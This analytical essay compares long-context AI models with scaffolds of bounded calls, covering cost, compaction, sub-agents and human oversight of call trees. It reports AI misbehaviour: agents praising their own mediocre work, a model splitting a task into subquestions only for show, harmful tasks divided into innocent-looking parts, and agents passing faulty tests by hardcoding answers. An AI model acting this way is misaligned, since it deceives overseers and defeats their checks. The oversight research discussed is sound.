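Subquadratic's price comparison makes Savant look more unusual than it is. It uses long-prompt prices for GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, at $0.20 per million input tokens, and for Haiku 5.5, at $0.50. For short prompts, OpenAI's September price for Luna and Anthropic's current price for Haiku are both $0.10, the same as Savant's. Savant is cheaper than Luna only for prompts above 272,000 tokens, and cheaper than Haiku only above 100,000.

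### What a faster method cannot do

Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, prove that if a standard conjecture holds, some problems can't be solved in much less than quadratic time. Their main example is finding the two most similar documents in a collection.

Each document becomes a list of ones and zeros that records which keywords it contains. The similarity of two documents is the number of keywords they share, divided by the square root of the product of their keyword counts. If one contract contains four of the keywords, another contains nine, and they share three, their similarity is 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.5.

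An obvious method compares all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Alman and Yu show that no algorithm can find the most similar pair in time proportional to *n*^(2 − *ε*), for any *ε* > 0, if the list of keywords is long enough. The length of that list still grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. The same limit holds for finding the least similar pair, or a pair that is only approximately the best. It applies to every algorithm, including sparse attention, designs that replace attention, and scaffolds.

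The proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Roughly, the conjecture is that no method is much faster than trying every combination of values when each condition can involve enough variables. Most of this field relies on it or on similar conjectures, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP.

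They also prove that a single unit of ordinary attention, with a small network before and after it, can tell whether any pair exceeds a given level of similarity. So the quadratic work in a standard transformer gives it an ability that a truly subquadratic model lacks on large enough inputs. They argue that the weights this requires are simple enough that training could plausibly find them, but they don't show that it does, and GPT-5 scored only 0.1 out of 100 at finding pairs in OOLONG-Pairs.

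The result is narrower than the title suggests, because it concerns only how the work grows for the hardest inputs as *n* increases. It doesn't show that a subquadratic model will fail to find a clause, count complaints or follow a plot. It also doesn't rule out a quadratic method that needs a hundred times less computation, or a subquadratic model that succeeds at a particular length. For example, a collection of 1,000 documents has only 499,500 pairs, and even a linear-time model does many billions of operations per token, so it has more than enough computation to compare every pair.

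The time limit also applies only to what the model does before it answers. A model with subquadratic attention could reason for longer, run a program that checks all the pairs, or call itself on each pair. The total work would then be quadratic again, which is consistent with the theorem.

The theorem gives no advantage to splitting. As with the duplicate customer records, a scaffold that covers every pair must put each of the twenty chunks in a call with every other chunk, which takes 190 calls of 100,000 tokens each. Those calls make 950 billion token comparisons, nearly twice as many as one call with the whole text. They also send 19 million tokens instead of one million, which would cost $152 instead of $8 on Fable 5.2 without caching.

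### Repeated instructions and duplicated reading

Every call needs its own instructions. If the company with 3,000 contracts sends 2,000 tokens of instructions with each one, it pays for six million extra tokens, which cost $48 on Fable 5.2. The contracts themselves cost $72 at 3,000 tokens each. Caching reduces the cost of the instructions to about $1.20, as long as they come before the contract in the prompt. Tools also add tokens, and Anthropic's standard set of browser tools takes about 6,600 in every request.

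Caching works less well when many calls run at once. OpenAI keeps cached text on individual machines, and above about 15 requests a minute it may send some requests to machines that don't have the text. It also caches nothing shorter than 1,024 tokens. At OpenAI's usual discount for cached text, someone who sends the same 300 tokens of instructions ten times would pay less by adding enough useful examples to reach that minimum.

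Duplicated reading can easily cost more than the hand-off notes. If each of the nine later runs in the 200-turn example has to load 100,000 tokens of program code that the previous run had already read, this adds about $12 on Fable 5.2, which cancels the entire saving from splitting. On GPT-6 Astra, it adds $28, which reduces the saving from $145 to $117.

Messages between agents are also expensive, because providers charge far more for the tokens a model writes than for the cached tokens it rereads. A 5,000-token note costs $0.20 to write on Fable 5.2, the same as rereading a million cached tokens. When rereading cached tokens cost more, summarising a long history often saved money. At the current price, a summary is worth writing only if it saves a great deal of rereading or improves the model's work. Summarising in the background doesn't necessarily reduce the cost. OpenAI made background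 compaction the default for its hosted agents in October, and warns that it may use more tokens.

The number of calls is the hardest part of the cost to predict. A limit on each call doesn't limit the total. Christiano's ten-level tree, for example, adds up to 1.1 billion person-days. If every call starts ten more, a tree with three levels below the first call has 1,111 calls, and a fourth level brings it to 11,111. At 10,000 input tokens per call, the smaller tree costs $89 on Fable 5.2 and the larger one $889, before any output. Sandlund's $300 bill for 100 questions came from this kind of excessive delegation.

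A single context can grow only until its window is full, which takes 250 turns for a million-token window at 4,000 tokens a turn. A tree of calls has no such limit, so the scaffold has to enforce a budget shared by all the branches. OpenAI has offered hard monthly spending limits since July 2026, but they apply to a whole project or organisation, so one runaway task could use up the money for all the others.

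## Which scaffolds newer models still need

Scaffolds add cost and delay, so developers have good reason to remove any part a new model doesn't need. If better models are going to make decomposition unnecessary, scaffolds should get simpler with each release. Some have, but developers have also kept certain parts and added others that older models couldn't use well.

### Anthropic's application builder

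The most detailed account comes from a developer at Anthropic who spent several months getting Claude to build complete web applications without human help.

Anthropic's earlier scaffold for this kind of work used Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent split a specification into a list of features, and another built them one at a time. Sonnet 4.5 lost coherence as its context filled. It also started wrapping up early when it seemed to be near its limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this, because the same run continued with a shortened history. Anthropic therefore used context resets, where a fresh agent takes over from a written hand-off note. The resets worked, but they made the system slower and more complicated, and each new agent depended on what the last one had written down.

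With Opus 4.5, the early stopping had largely disappeared. The developer dropped the resets and ran the whole build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. In a later post, Anthropic calls the resets "dead weight" and warns that keeping such scaffolds can limit what a better model does.

The new scaffold had three agents. A planner turned a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The planner left out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake there would spread into everything built on it. A generator built the application in "sprints", one feature at a time. An evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would, and failed the sprint if any score fell below a threshold. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. The agreement for one program's level editor had 27 criteria.

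The developer used a separate evaluator because agents tend to praise their own work, even when it is plainly mediocre. Making the evaluator sceptical proved much easier than making the generator critical of itself. This fits Cognition's experience that its code reviewer works best without the coder's context. The evaluator still needed several rounds of tuning. In early runs, it found real problems but then rated them unimportant and approved the work.

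### Twenty times the price

To see whether the scaffold was worth using, the developer gave Opus 4.5 the same request twice, first without it and then with it. The request was for a program for making retro video games, with level and character editors and a mode for playing the games.

The scaffold cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but its games didn't work. Characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls, because the code connecting them to the game was broken. The scaffold's planner expanded the request into 16 features, including animation and sound, spread over ten sprints. The scaffold's games were playable, although a character sank into a platform it had landed on and a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

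That is a big difference in quality, since a game maker is useless if its games don't run. But the comparison rests on one build of each kind, judged by the person who designed the scaffold. Besides dividing the work, the scaffold gave the generator a fuller specification, outside feedback and far more money. A single agent with the same specification and budget might have tested its own program and found the broken controls.

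### What Opus 4.6 made unnecessary

The developer later tried to simplify the scaffold. The first attempt was a radical cut, which made the results worse, and it was unclear which missing part had caused the decline. The developer then removed one part at a time. Meanwhile, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which was better at planning, long tasks and finding things in long contexts.

The sprints were removed first, so the generator built the whole application in one run and the evaluator checked it at the end. The planner was kept because, without it, the generator started coding straight away and produced an application with fewer features.

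| Part of the scaffold | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Yes | No | No |
| One feature at a time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planner that writes the specification | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate evaluator | No | After each sprint | At the end |

Whether the evaluator was still worth its cost depended on the task. Opus 4.5 worked close to the limit of its ability, so the evaluator caught important problems throughout the build. Opus 4.6 could do more of the same work correctly by itself, so the evaluator was a waste of money on those parts, though it still helped with the hardest ones.

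For example, the developer asked the new version to build a browser-based music production program. The job took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The evaluator then found that some features only looked finished. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no controls. On its second check, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off but recorded nothing.

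The sprints split one long job into parts that the model could manage, and a better model could manage the whole job. The planner and the evaluator do different work from the generator. A larger window wouldn't make an agent judge its own code more fairly, so it makes sense that the evaluator outlasted the sprints. However, the two published builds used different requests as well as different models. They show that Opus 4.6 could work without sprints, but not whether sprints would have improved the music program.

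The developer doesn't expect scaffolds to disappear. The post concludes that the range of useful ones "doesn't shrink as models improve. Instead, it moves".

### Compaction helps some models more than others

Compaction is part of a scaffold, and newer models benefit from it more. Anthropic tested this on the 1,266 web-search questions in BrowseComp. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent regardless of its token budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 scored 68 percent and Opus 4.6 84 percent.

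The newer models were better at searching in general, so compaction doesn't explain the whole rise from 43 to 84. Comparing different token limits for the same model is more useful. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 confirms that a higher limit helped both Opus models but not Sonnet 4.5. On very hard questions, Opus 4.6 improved considerably as its limit rose from one million to ten million tokens. Anthropic says this is because Claude has become better at choosing what to remember.

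The company has also let the context grow longer before summarising it. Summarising started at 50,000 tokens in the main test of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, compared with 200,000 for Mythos 5 in June.

Anthropic also let Opus 4.6 write code to filter search results before they entered the context, instead of deciding in advance which results the model should read. This raised the model's BrowseComp score from 45.3 to 61.6 percent.

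### The gain from sub-agents

Sub-agents have improved BrowseComp scores for every recent Claude model with a published comparison. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's system cards, except those for Opus 4.8, which come from R&D World (2026). The last column gives the reduction in wrong answers as a share of the single agent's total.

| Model | One agent | Best multi-agent score | Gain in points | Errors removed |
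|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0 | 82.1 | 8.1 | 31% |
| Opus 4.6 | about 84 | 86.6 | 2.8 | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 4.2 | 27% |
| Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 5.3 | 44% |
| Opus 5 | 90.5 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 33% |

The gain from sub-agents isn't clearly shrinking. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the weakest model in the table, gained the most points, as one would expect if sub-agents mainly made up for a model's weakness. But Mythos 5 gained nearly twice as much as Opus 4.6, although it had less room to improve. Opus 5 gained less than Mythos 5. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic was improving its multi-agent scaffolds at the same time.

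Those improvements are relevant to bounded calls. For Opus 4.6, an orchestrator without search tools delegated all research to sub-agents. Anthropic compared this design with two others for Mythos 5. In one, a fixed team of agents worked in parallel and messaged one another. In the other, a lead agent could do its own research while its sub-agents worked, and could give the same sub-agents new instructions later.

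The original design is the closest of the three to HCH. Each sub-agent starts fresh, does one subtask and returns a result, and the orchestrator waits until all of them have finished. This design beat a single agent, but it was the least efficient way to use several agents. At every level of accuracy, at least one of the newer designs was faster and used fewer tokens. The original was slower because the orchestrator had to wait. Anthropic thinks it probably used more tokens because each new sub-agent had to be given background that a long-lived one would already have had.

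### Whether the budgets were equal

The highest score for Mythos 5 comes from an unequal comparison. The single agent could use up to ten million tokens, while the winning design allowed each agent one million and set no cap on the number of sub-agents.

The fixed teams are a fairer test. Ten agents with a million tokens each had the same combined limit as the single agent, and they scored 4.2 points higher. Even the team of three, with a combined limit of only three million, beat the best single agent. A higher limit can't explain these results, but Anthropic says the gains did come with higher token use. The single agent also had to summarise its context every 200,000 tokens, so it may have lost details that a team could keep in several separate contexts.

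Teams of ten agents also worked 2.7 times as fast as one agent, a figure Anthropic calculated from token counts and the time spent on tools. The gain came from the hard questions. On easier questions, which earlier Claude models had answered correctly at least 50 percent of the time, the typical question took the team slightly longer than it took one agent, because coordination used up the time that parallel work saved.

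On ProgramBench, the program-rebuilding test, a team of five Mythos 5 agents scored 7.9 points higher than one agent, but each agent could use a million tokens, so the team had up to five times the budget. Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 also reports ProgramBench results for one agent given that larger budget in stages. The agent works on a program in five successive runs, each with a fresh context of up to a million tokens and the code left by the previous run.

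| Model | After one run | After five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 90% |
| Mythos 5 | 84% | 93% |
| Opus 5 | 83% | 93% |

Mythos 5 gained nine points from four more runs, about as much as it gained from four more agents. The test conditions may have differed somewhat, but most of the team's advantage in quality probably came from the larger budget. The team also reached a 60 percent pass rate 3.2 times as fast as one agent. The speed-up was 2.2 times for Opus 5 and, according to Anthropic's September system card, two times for Fable 5.1. Between these tests, Anthropic changed how it calculated time, so the lower figures don't necessarily show a decline.

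The successive runs amount to context resets, with the unfinished code serving as the hand-off note. Anthropic no longer needed resets to stop a model from finishing early, but resets were still useful because they gave the model another million tokens to work with. The benefit was about the same for all three models.

### Notes that outlast the context

An agent can also keep notes in files and read them when it needs them. A memory folder raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 60.4 to 67.2 percent on BrowseComp-Plus, where each answer draws on several documents. Sonnet 4.5 had gained nothing from longer compaction on BrowseComp, so some models may do better with files than with summaries.

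Newer models write better notes. Anthropic gave several Claude models a memory folder while they played a Pokémon game. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town. It had written 31 files, which mostly repeated what other characters said and included two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges, which mark progress through the game, and had ten files sorted into directories. One listed lessons from its own failures, such as which enemy to knock out before that enemy could use a sleep attack.

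The same scaffold can help a better model more. According to Anthropic, a notes file improved Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. The company doesn't give the underlying scores, and one game is weak evidence. Still, the result goes against the idea that all scaffolding just makes up for a model's weaknesses, because then it should help the stronger model less.

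According to the same announcement, another kind of scaffold became unnecessary. Earlier Claude models had struggled with Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools such as maps and navigation aids, but Fable 5 finished the game using only screenshots. The maps had provided information that the earlier models couldn't work out from the picture. Notes preserve what the model itself has worked out, so their value depends on the quality of its conclusions.

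OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent, when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Codex had relied on compaction, and each new summary could leave out why an attempted fix had failed. Astra can instead keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows, including messages and test results that it left out of its notes. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature and planned to make it the default. If the agent tries a fix on Monday that breaks the login page, and someone asks for the same fix on Thursday, a summary might include only the fact that the login page works. The agent can still find the failed test by searching the old window.

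Anthropic keeps a similar record of each run outside the context. Both companies have added external storage for models that already had large context windows, much as recursive language models store long prompts externally.

### One model under two scaffolds

The clearest recent measurement of how much a scaffold matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The score depends on which levels a model completes and how many actions it needs compared with human players.

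In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with one scaffold and 99.9 percent with another. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which is deliberately simple and identical for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward only the visible notes it selects. The higher score comes from a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own context features to keep Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and to compact the history when it gets too long.

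The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings. The table compares the scaffolds at the same settings and gives the total cost of each test to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, reasoning kept | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
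| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra performed almost perfectly at every reasoning effort setting when its reasoning was preserved. With the standard scaffold, it did much better at higher reasoning effort but never came close to that level. On the games it solved both ways, Astra used 49 percent fewer tokens in total with its reasoning preserved.

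OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard scaffold discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could see its past moves with brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. For example, the model might suspect that red tiles open doors and step right onto one to find out. If only the move survives, the next call shows a step to the right without the reason for it, and the model has to work out the game again.

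Keeping the reasoning and replacing the deletions with compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has reason to prefer tests that use its own features, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra also support this finding.

This seems to conflict with the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which reasoning models worked reliably with their earlier reasoning removed. The results differ because of the tasks. A model keeping a running sum needs only the latest total, but a model playing an unfamiliar game may need a half-tested guess about the rules 50 moves later, and the list of moves doesn't include that guess.

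The result is therefore good evidence against splitting a task into calls at points where the model is still working something out. It isn't evidence for longer windows, because OpenAI got its improvement with a limit of 175,000 tokens. It also isn't evidence against giving a self-contained subtask to a sub-agent, because the caller may need only the answer.

Models have also become far better at working from notes alone. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7, both tested without features like OpenAI's. Astra scored 62.7 percent within the same limits, under the standard scaffold. It invented a compact shorthand for its notes, in which "retract10 to2" meant shortening one of the game's mechanisms to length two. Astra still gained over 35 points when ARC Prize relaxed the limits.

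A third scaffold let Astra run code, and the model built its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. A developer might once have built such tools into the scaffold by hand. Sutton's bitter lesson is a much stronger argument against hand-built tools than against tools the model writes itself.

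Strands Agents reports an even larger effect from its open-source scaffold. Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent in that scaffold, compared with 30.16 percent under ARC Prize's standard conditions. This is a vendor's result for its own product, and the two scores may not come from the same games. ARC Prize now publishes results for both the standard scaffold and the companies' own context features, because a single score doesn't show how much is due to the model and how much to the software around it.

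### How mathematical systems divide the work

The main mathematical results of late 2026 would be a good test of whether very hard thinking can be split up, but OpenAI has published little about how its systems were organised. In its launch post for Astra, the company announced two results about the gaps between prime numbers. One proves that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. The other improves a bound on unusually large gaps, and one term in that bound hadn't changed for more than 80 years.

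OpenAI released the proofs with an abridged chain of thought for both results. It didn't say in the announcement whether one long run found the main ideas or many agents each contributed a part. Sandlund says OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, so it has divided mathematical work on a very large scale. But we can't tell from the number of agents alone whether they proved separate lemmas, as in the HCH example, or mostly made independent attempts at the same problem.

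## Whether people can oversee a long context or a tree of calls

Mathematicians can check OpenAI's proofs about prime gaps without knowing how its systems divided the work, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how it was found. Most work can't be checked this way. If a model advises a company to buy a rival, the company may not learn for five years whether the advice was good. Until then, someone has to judge the advice by the reasoning behind it, which may run to a million tokens.

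Long before models had large windows, some alignment researchers wanted bounded calls because they thought people could judge small pieces of work when they couldn't judge the whole. A larger window doesn't by itself change that, but checking small pieces has its own problems.

### Judging the work or the result

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) sets out the argument behind Ought's work. It contrasts outcome-based systems, which learn from how good their final results are, with process-based systems, which consist of steps that people understand and supervise directly.

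Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. An outcome-based system would learn to give the kinds of answers that had scored well before. A process-based system would clarify the question, search for studies and check each one against the same criteria, such as whether it was a randomised trial and whether its participants resembled the person asking. It would then summarise the studies that met the criteria. A person can check whether one study was a randomised trial without reading the others.

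To build such a system, developers have to split a long task into short ones that each make sense alone. Ought calls this factored cognition, and HCH is an extreme version of it. Stuhlmüller and Byun don't require a person to design the split, since dividing a task is itself a task that a model could do under supervision.

They give two main reasons to supervise the process. First, the outcomes of long-range forecasts and policy decisions arrive too late to train on. Second, a capable system that learns from measured outcomes will eventually have an incentive to tamper with the measurement if that is easier than doing the job. They also argue that a model with little computation and memory for each step has less room to build up knowledge its overseers can't follow, which bears directly on how large calls should be.

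Stuhlmüller and Byun agree that training a whole system on its final results nearly always improves the score, but they see such training as a threat to oversight because the system's parts may stop doing what their names suggest. Their example is MuZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at expert level. One of its networks takes a state and a move and gives the next state, as a model of the game would. Training rewarded the networks jointly for choosing good moves, so the "states" passed between them needn't correspond to anything a chess player would recognise.

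They also concede that the bitter lesson has held in computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end training left structured systems far behind.

Ivan Vendrov doubts that process-based systems would be easier to understand once they got complicated. He thinks he could predict the failures of a system trained for a known outcome in a known environment better than those of an equally good program with thousands of lines of human-written code. He suggests people might do better to spend their limited attention on specifying the outcome. This is a fair worry about a tree of several hundred calls, even when each call is clear by itself.

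People can also supervise steps without splitting the context. In 2023, OpenAI trained models on maths problems in two ways, rewarding either each correct step or only a correct final answer. Rewarding the steps worked significantly better, even when the researchers judged the models only by their final answers. The steps were all part of one chain of thought, so supervising steps doesn't by itself require bounded calls. But a person can read the solution to a maths problem in a few minutes, and the case for splitting concerns much longer work.

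### Overseers who see only a few words

Another of Christiano's reasons for keeping inputs small was to make the overseer harder to manipulate. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders (2018) found two kinds of overseer in Christiano's writing. A "high bandwidth" overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much as that time allows. A "low bandwidth" overseer can look only at inputs from a fixed, finite set, and has to pass on everything else without looking at it.

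The low-bandwidth version defends against inputs that would turn an overseer against the system, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. One corrupted overseer could send the same input to others. Adding more copies of the overseer wouldn't help because the same input could corrupt them all, just as voting fails when every call makes the same mistake. But if the set of possible inputs is small enough, researchers can search it for dangerous ones in advance.

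Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. Saunders calculates that this range corresponds to 10 to 38 words of ordinary English. One person would need about 400 working years to test 10⁸ inputs at 30 seconds each, so a large team could do it, but no team could test 10³⁰.

This security severely limits what the overseer can do. If a person responds only to a finite list of inputs, a lookup table of the responses could replace the person. The scheme therefore works only if enough lookups, combined in the right way, amount to good reasoning. The overseer also loses any skill that depends on seeing the whole, and so could not translate a sentence by reading it from start to finish. Christiano accepted such losses, provided the system could still learn to use outside help, such as human translators, safely. Saunders became more nervous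 about whether the approach would work.

No commercial system comes close to meeting these limits. Even the 8,000-token contexts in Sandlund's study hold about 6,000 words, more than 150 times Christiano's upper figure. Short calls still offer some protection, because a malicious passage in one document directly reaches only the call that reads it, though it can spread if that call repeats it in its answer. The argument about reading time also applies to such calls, but Christiano's security argument doesn't, because nobody has searched their possible inputs.

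### Judging summaries without reading the book

OpenAI tried recursive oversight on a real task when Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). OpenAI described the project as a test of alignment techniques for work that people find hard to evaluate (*Summarizing books with human feedback*, 2021).

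GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words, so software cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and usually needed two more rounds to reach a summary of the whole book. At each step, its input also included as many summaries of earlier parts as would fit in the window.

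Human labellers supervised one step at a time. They either wrote a summary or chose the better of two that the model had written, and the reward for one step did not affect any other step. Writing a summary for one step took a labeller 10 to 15 minutes. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours, and summarizing it took at least another hour, so splitting the task cut the human time for each training example by a factor of more than 50.

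For the final test, two labellers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent for the model to have seen. They gave six points out of seven to more than 5 percent of the best model's summaries, and five points to more than 15 percent. Human-written summaries scored much higher on average. The model often listed events where a person would have told a story.

The project also showed that labellers could approve every single step and still end up with a poor summary. They compared each summary with the text the model had received for that step. Above the lowest level, that text was a set of summaries, so labellers treated any mistake made lower down as fact. Whole-book summaries got clearly lower ratings than any single kind of step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors adding up. Labellers also agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

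Wu and colleagues point out that a reader can use the tree to trace a statement in the final summary back to the original passage. But reading that passage alone may not reveal an error. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A reader who checked the summary against that passage might well make the same mistake.

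The researchers would have liked labellers to consult the original book, perhaps with a model answering questions about it, but the models of the time couldn't take in enough text. A current model could read an entire 100,000-word novel, about 133,000 tokens, and mention the dance. So longer windows can help with oversight, although the labeller then has to trust the model that did the reading.

### Following one answer down a tree

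Suppose a model works out its advice about buying the rival in a single run of a million tokens. That is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

Now suppose the model does the same work as a tree of calls. The first call splits its question into eight subquestions, each handled by a new call that splits its own question into eight, and so on for three levels below the first call. That makes 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 calls. At 2,000 tokens each, they take over 58 hours to read, longer than the single run does.

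The tree saves time only if the overseer can leave most of it unread. If someone disputes the estimate of the rival's debts, the overseer can read the first call, then the subquestion about the rival's finances, then the one about its loans, and then the one about a particular bank agreement. Reading these four calls takes 24 minutes. Adding another level would bring the tree to 4,681 calls and 468 hours of reading, but would add only six minutes to a check like this one.

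Saunders quotes Christiano's account of playing a game based on this principle. Two debaters disagree about what is in a picture that the judge can't see. One says it shows a cat, because it has pointed ears, and defends that with a simpler claim about two lines that meet at an angle of 60 degrees. The claims keep getting simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge then looks at. If each step narrows the dispute to one of eight regions, seven steps are enough for a picture of a million pixels. After three rounds, Christiano thought an honest debater could win quite easily.

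In the game, an opponent has a strong incentive to find the false claim. An overseer of a real tree may have no such help, and without it the 24 minutes are of little use. An overseer who chose a branch at random at each level would have a 1 in 512 chance of reaching a particular bad answer at the bottom. With a helper who chose the right branch 80 percent of the time at each level, the overseer would reach it about half the time.

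Reading a random sample has a similar limit. In two hours, the overseer could read 20 of the 585 calls. If 5 percent of the calls contained a serious fault, the overseer would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one call contained a serious fault, the chance would be about 3 percent. Sampling can therefore show that serious faults are common, but it will usually miss a rare one.

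A helper could also point to a line in a single long transcript, but a line that comes after 600,000 tokens may depend on any of them, and the overseer can't tell which ones mattered. *Spine* proposes marking where each subtask begins and ends. This would make the transcript easier to navigate, but the model would still have had access to all of it. In the tree, a call could use only its own 2,000 tokens and what the model had learned in training.

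This is an advantage if those 2,000 tokens are enough to judge the answer. They aren't enough for the proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*, or for identifying a speaker from hints scattered through a script, a task Xu and colleagues found hard to split. In general, if a model can't answer a question properly from a small piece of the text, a person given the same piece can't check the answer properly either.

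The experiment with small Go boards shows how splitting can help when a short piece contains everything needed. An overseer would have found fewer correct answers supported by wrong reasons in the recursive model's proofs than in the long chains.

### Calls that are too big for people

The 24-minute figure also depends on each call being 2,000 tokens long, and developers choose the length to suit the model. The table gives reading times for calls of different sizes at the same speed.

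| Input or call | Size | Time to read one | Time to read a path of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's upper figure, probably unsafe | 38 words | 9 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Passage in the book project | 600 tokens | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Call in the example above | 2,000 tokens | 6 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Context in Sandlund's study | 8,000 tokens | 24 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| Mythos 5's context before summarising | 200,000 tokens | 10 hours | 40 hours |
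| One agent's limit in Anthropic's teams | 1 million tokens | 50 hours | 200 hours |

Reading a path of four calls at Mythos 5's size would take a full working week. Such calls count as bounded when the concern is cost or context rot, but a person can't use them the way Ought intended.

Calls will probably move further in this direction for the sake of efficiency. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, very short calls save less money as models become more accurate. In Anthropic's comparison of agent teams, the design most like HCH was the least efficient. Teams whose members message one another leave records that are harder to read, because an agent's answer may depend on any message it has received.

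A developer could still use smaller calls than efficiency favours and accept the lost efficiency, at least for the most important decisions. Models could also read the large calls and write short claims about them that people can check. Some companies still plan to use this kind of help. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge an AI's work, part of Google DeepMind's first line of defence.

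### Harmless parts and misleading splits

A person who reads a call carefully may see nothing wrong with it, even if it is part of a harmful task. Suppose one call lists the employees who can approve payments, another finds out which of them are on holiday, and a third drafts an urgent request for a transfer. Each looks like ordinary office work, and only someone who saw all three together would suspect fraud.

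Saunders gives a subtler example, in which nobody intends any harm. A system trying to help its user makes one call to ask what the user values and a second to ask which action is best according to those values. Both questions sound sensible, but the first answer is only a rough description of what the user wants. The second call searches for the action that scores highest on that description, and the user may hate that action.

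An overseer can reduce this risk by starting at the top of the tree and reading the questions as well as the answers, since the call that ordered all three pieces of office work is the most likely to look suspicious. That won't work if the requests come from different branches that nobody reads together. Christiano's small inputs make this worse, because they protect each overseer from manipulation by hiding most of the task, which also hides how the pieces fit together.

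The visible split may also not be how the model reached its answer. The model might decide at the start that the company should buy the rival, ask eight subquestions for show, and ignore any reply that doesn't fit. All 585 calls could be accurate without having influenced the advice.

A tree makes this easier to test than a long transcript. The overseer can change one reply, for example by making the rival's debts ten times as large, and rerun the call above it. If the advice stays the same, the debts probably weren't a reason for it, unless other evidence was strong enough to outweigh them. In the example, each rerun takes 2,000 tokens. Testing an early edit in a single run would mean repeating nearly all of the million tokens that followed.

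Training may make such mismatches more common. By the end of training, Moonshot rewarded the Kimi K2.5 orchestrator only for the final result, which is what Stuhlmüller and Byun warned against. This training will favour requests that get better results from sub-agents, even if they are oddly worded and a person can't tell what they mean. Moonshot didn't train the sub-agents at the same time, which should limit the drift, because the orchestrator and sub-agents couldn't learn a private code together.

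Reading one long chain of thought instead of a tree of calls also has difficulties. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Oversight research most needs a direct comparison here. Researchers could give people the same faulty work, either as one transcript or as a tree of calls, and count how many faults they find per hour. Wu and colleagues measured how much time splitting saved, but not how many errors their labellers caught. We have better evidence about models as checkers, such as Cognition's code reviewer. A recent study of cheating also tested an AI reviewer, which saw one short submission at a time.

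### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code was bound to fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as described. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for instance by adding a line that returned the expected wrong answer for that one input.

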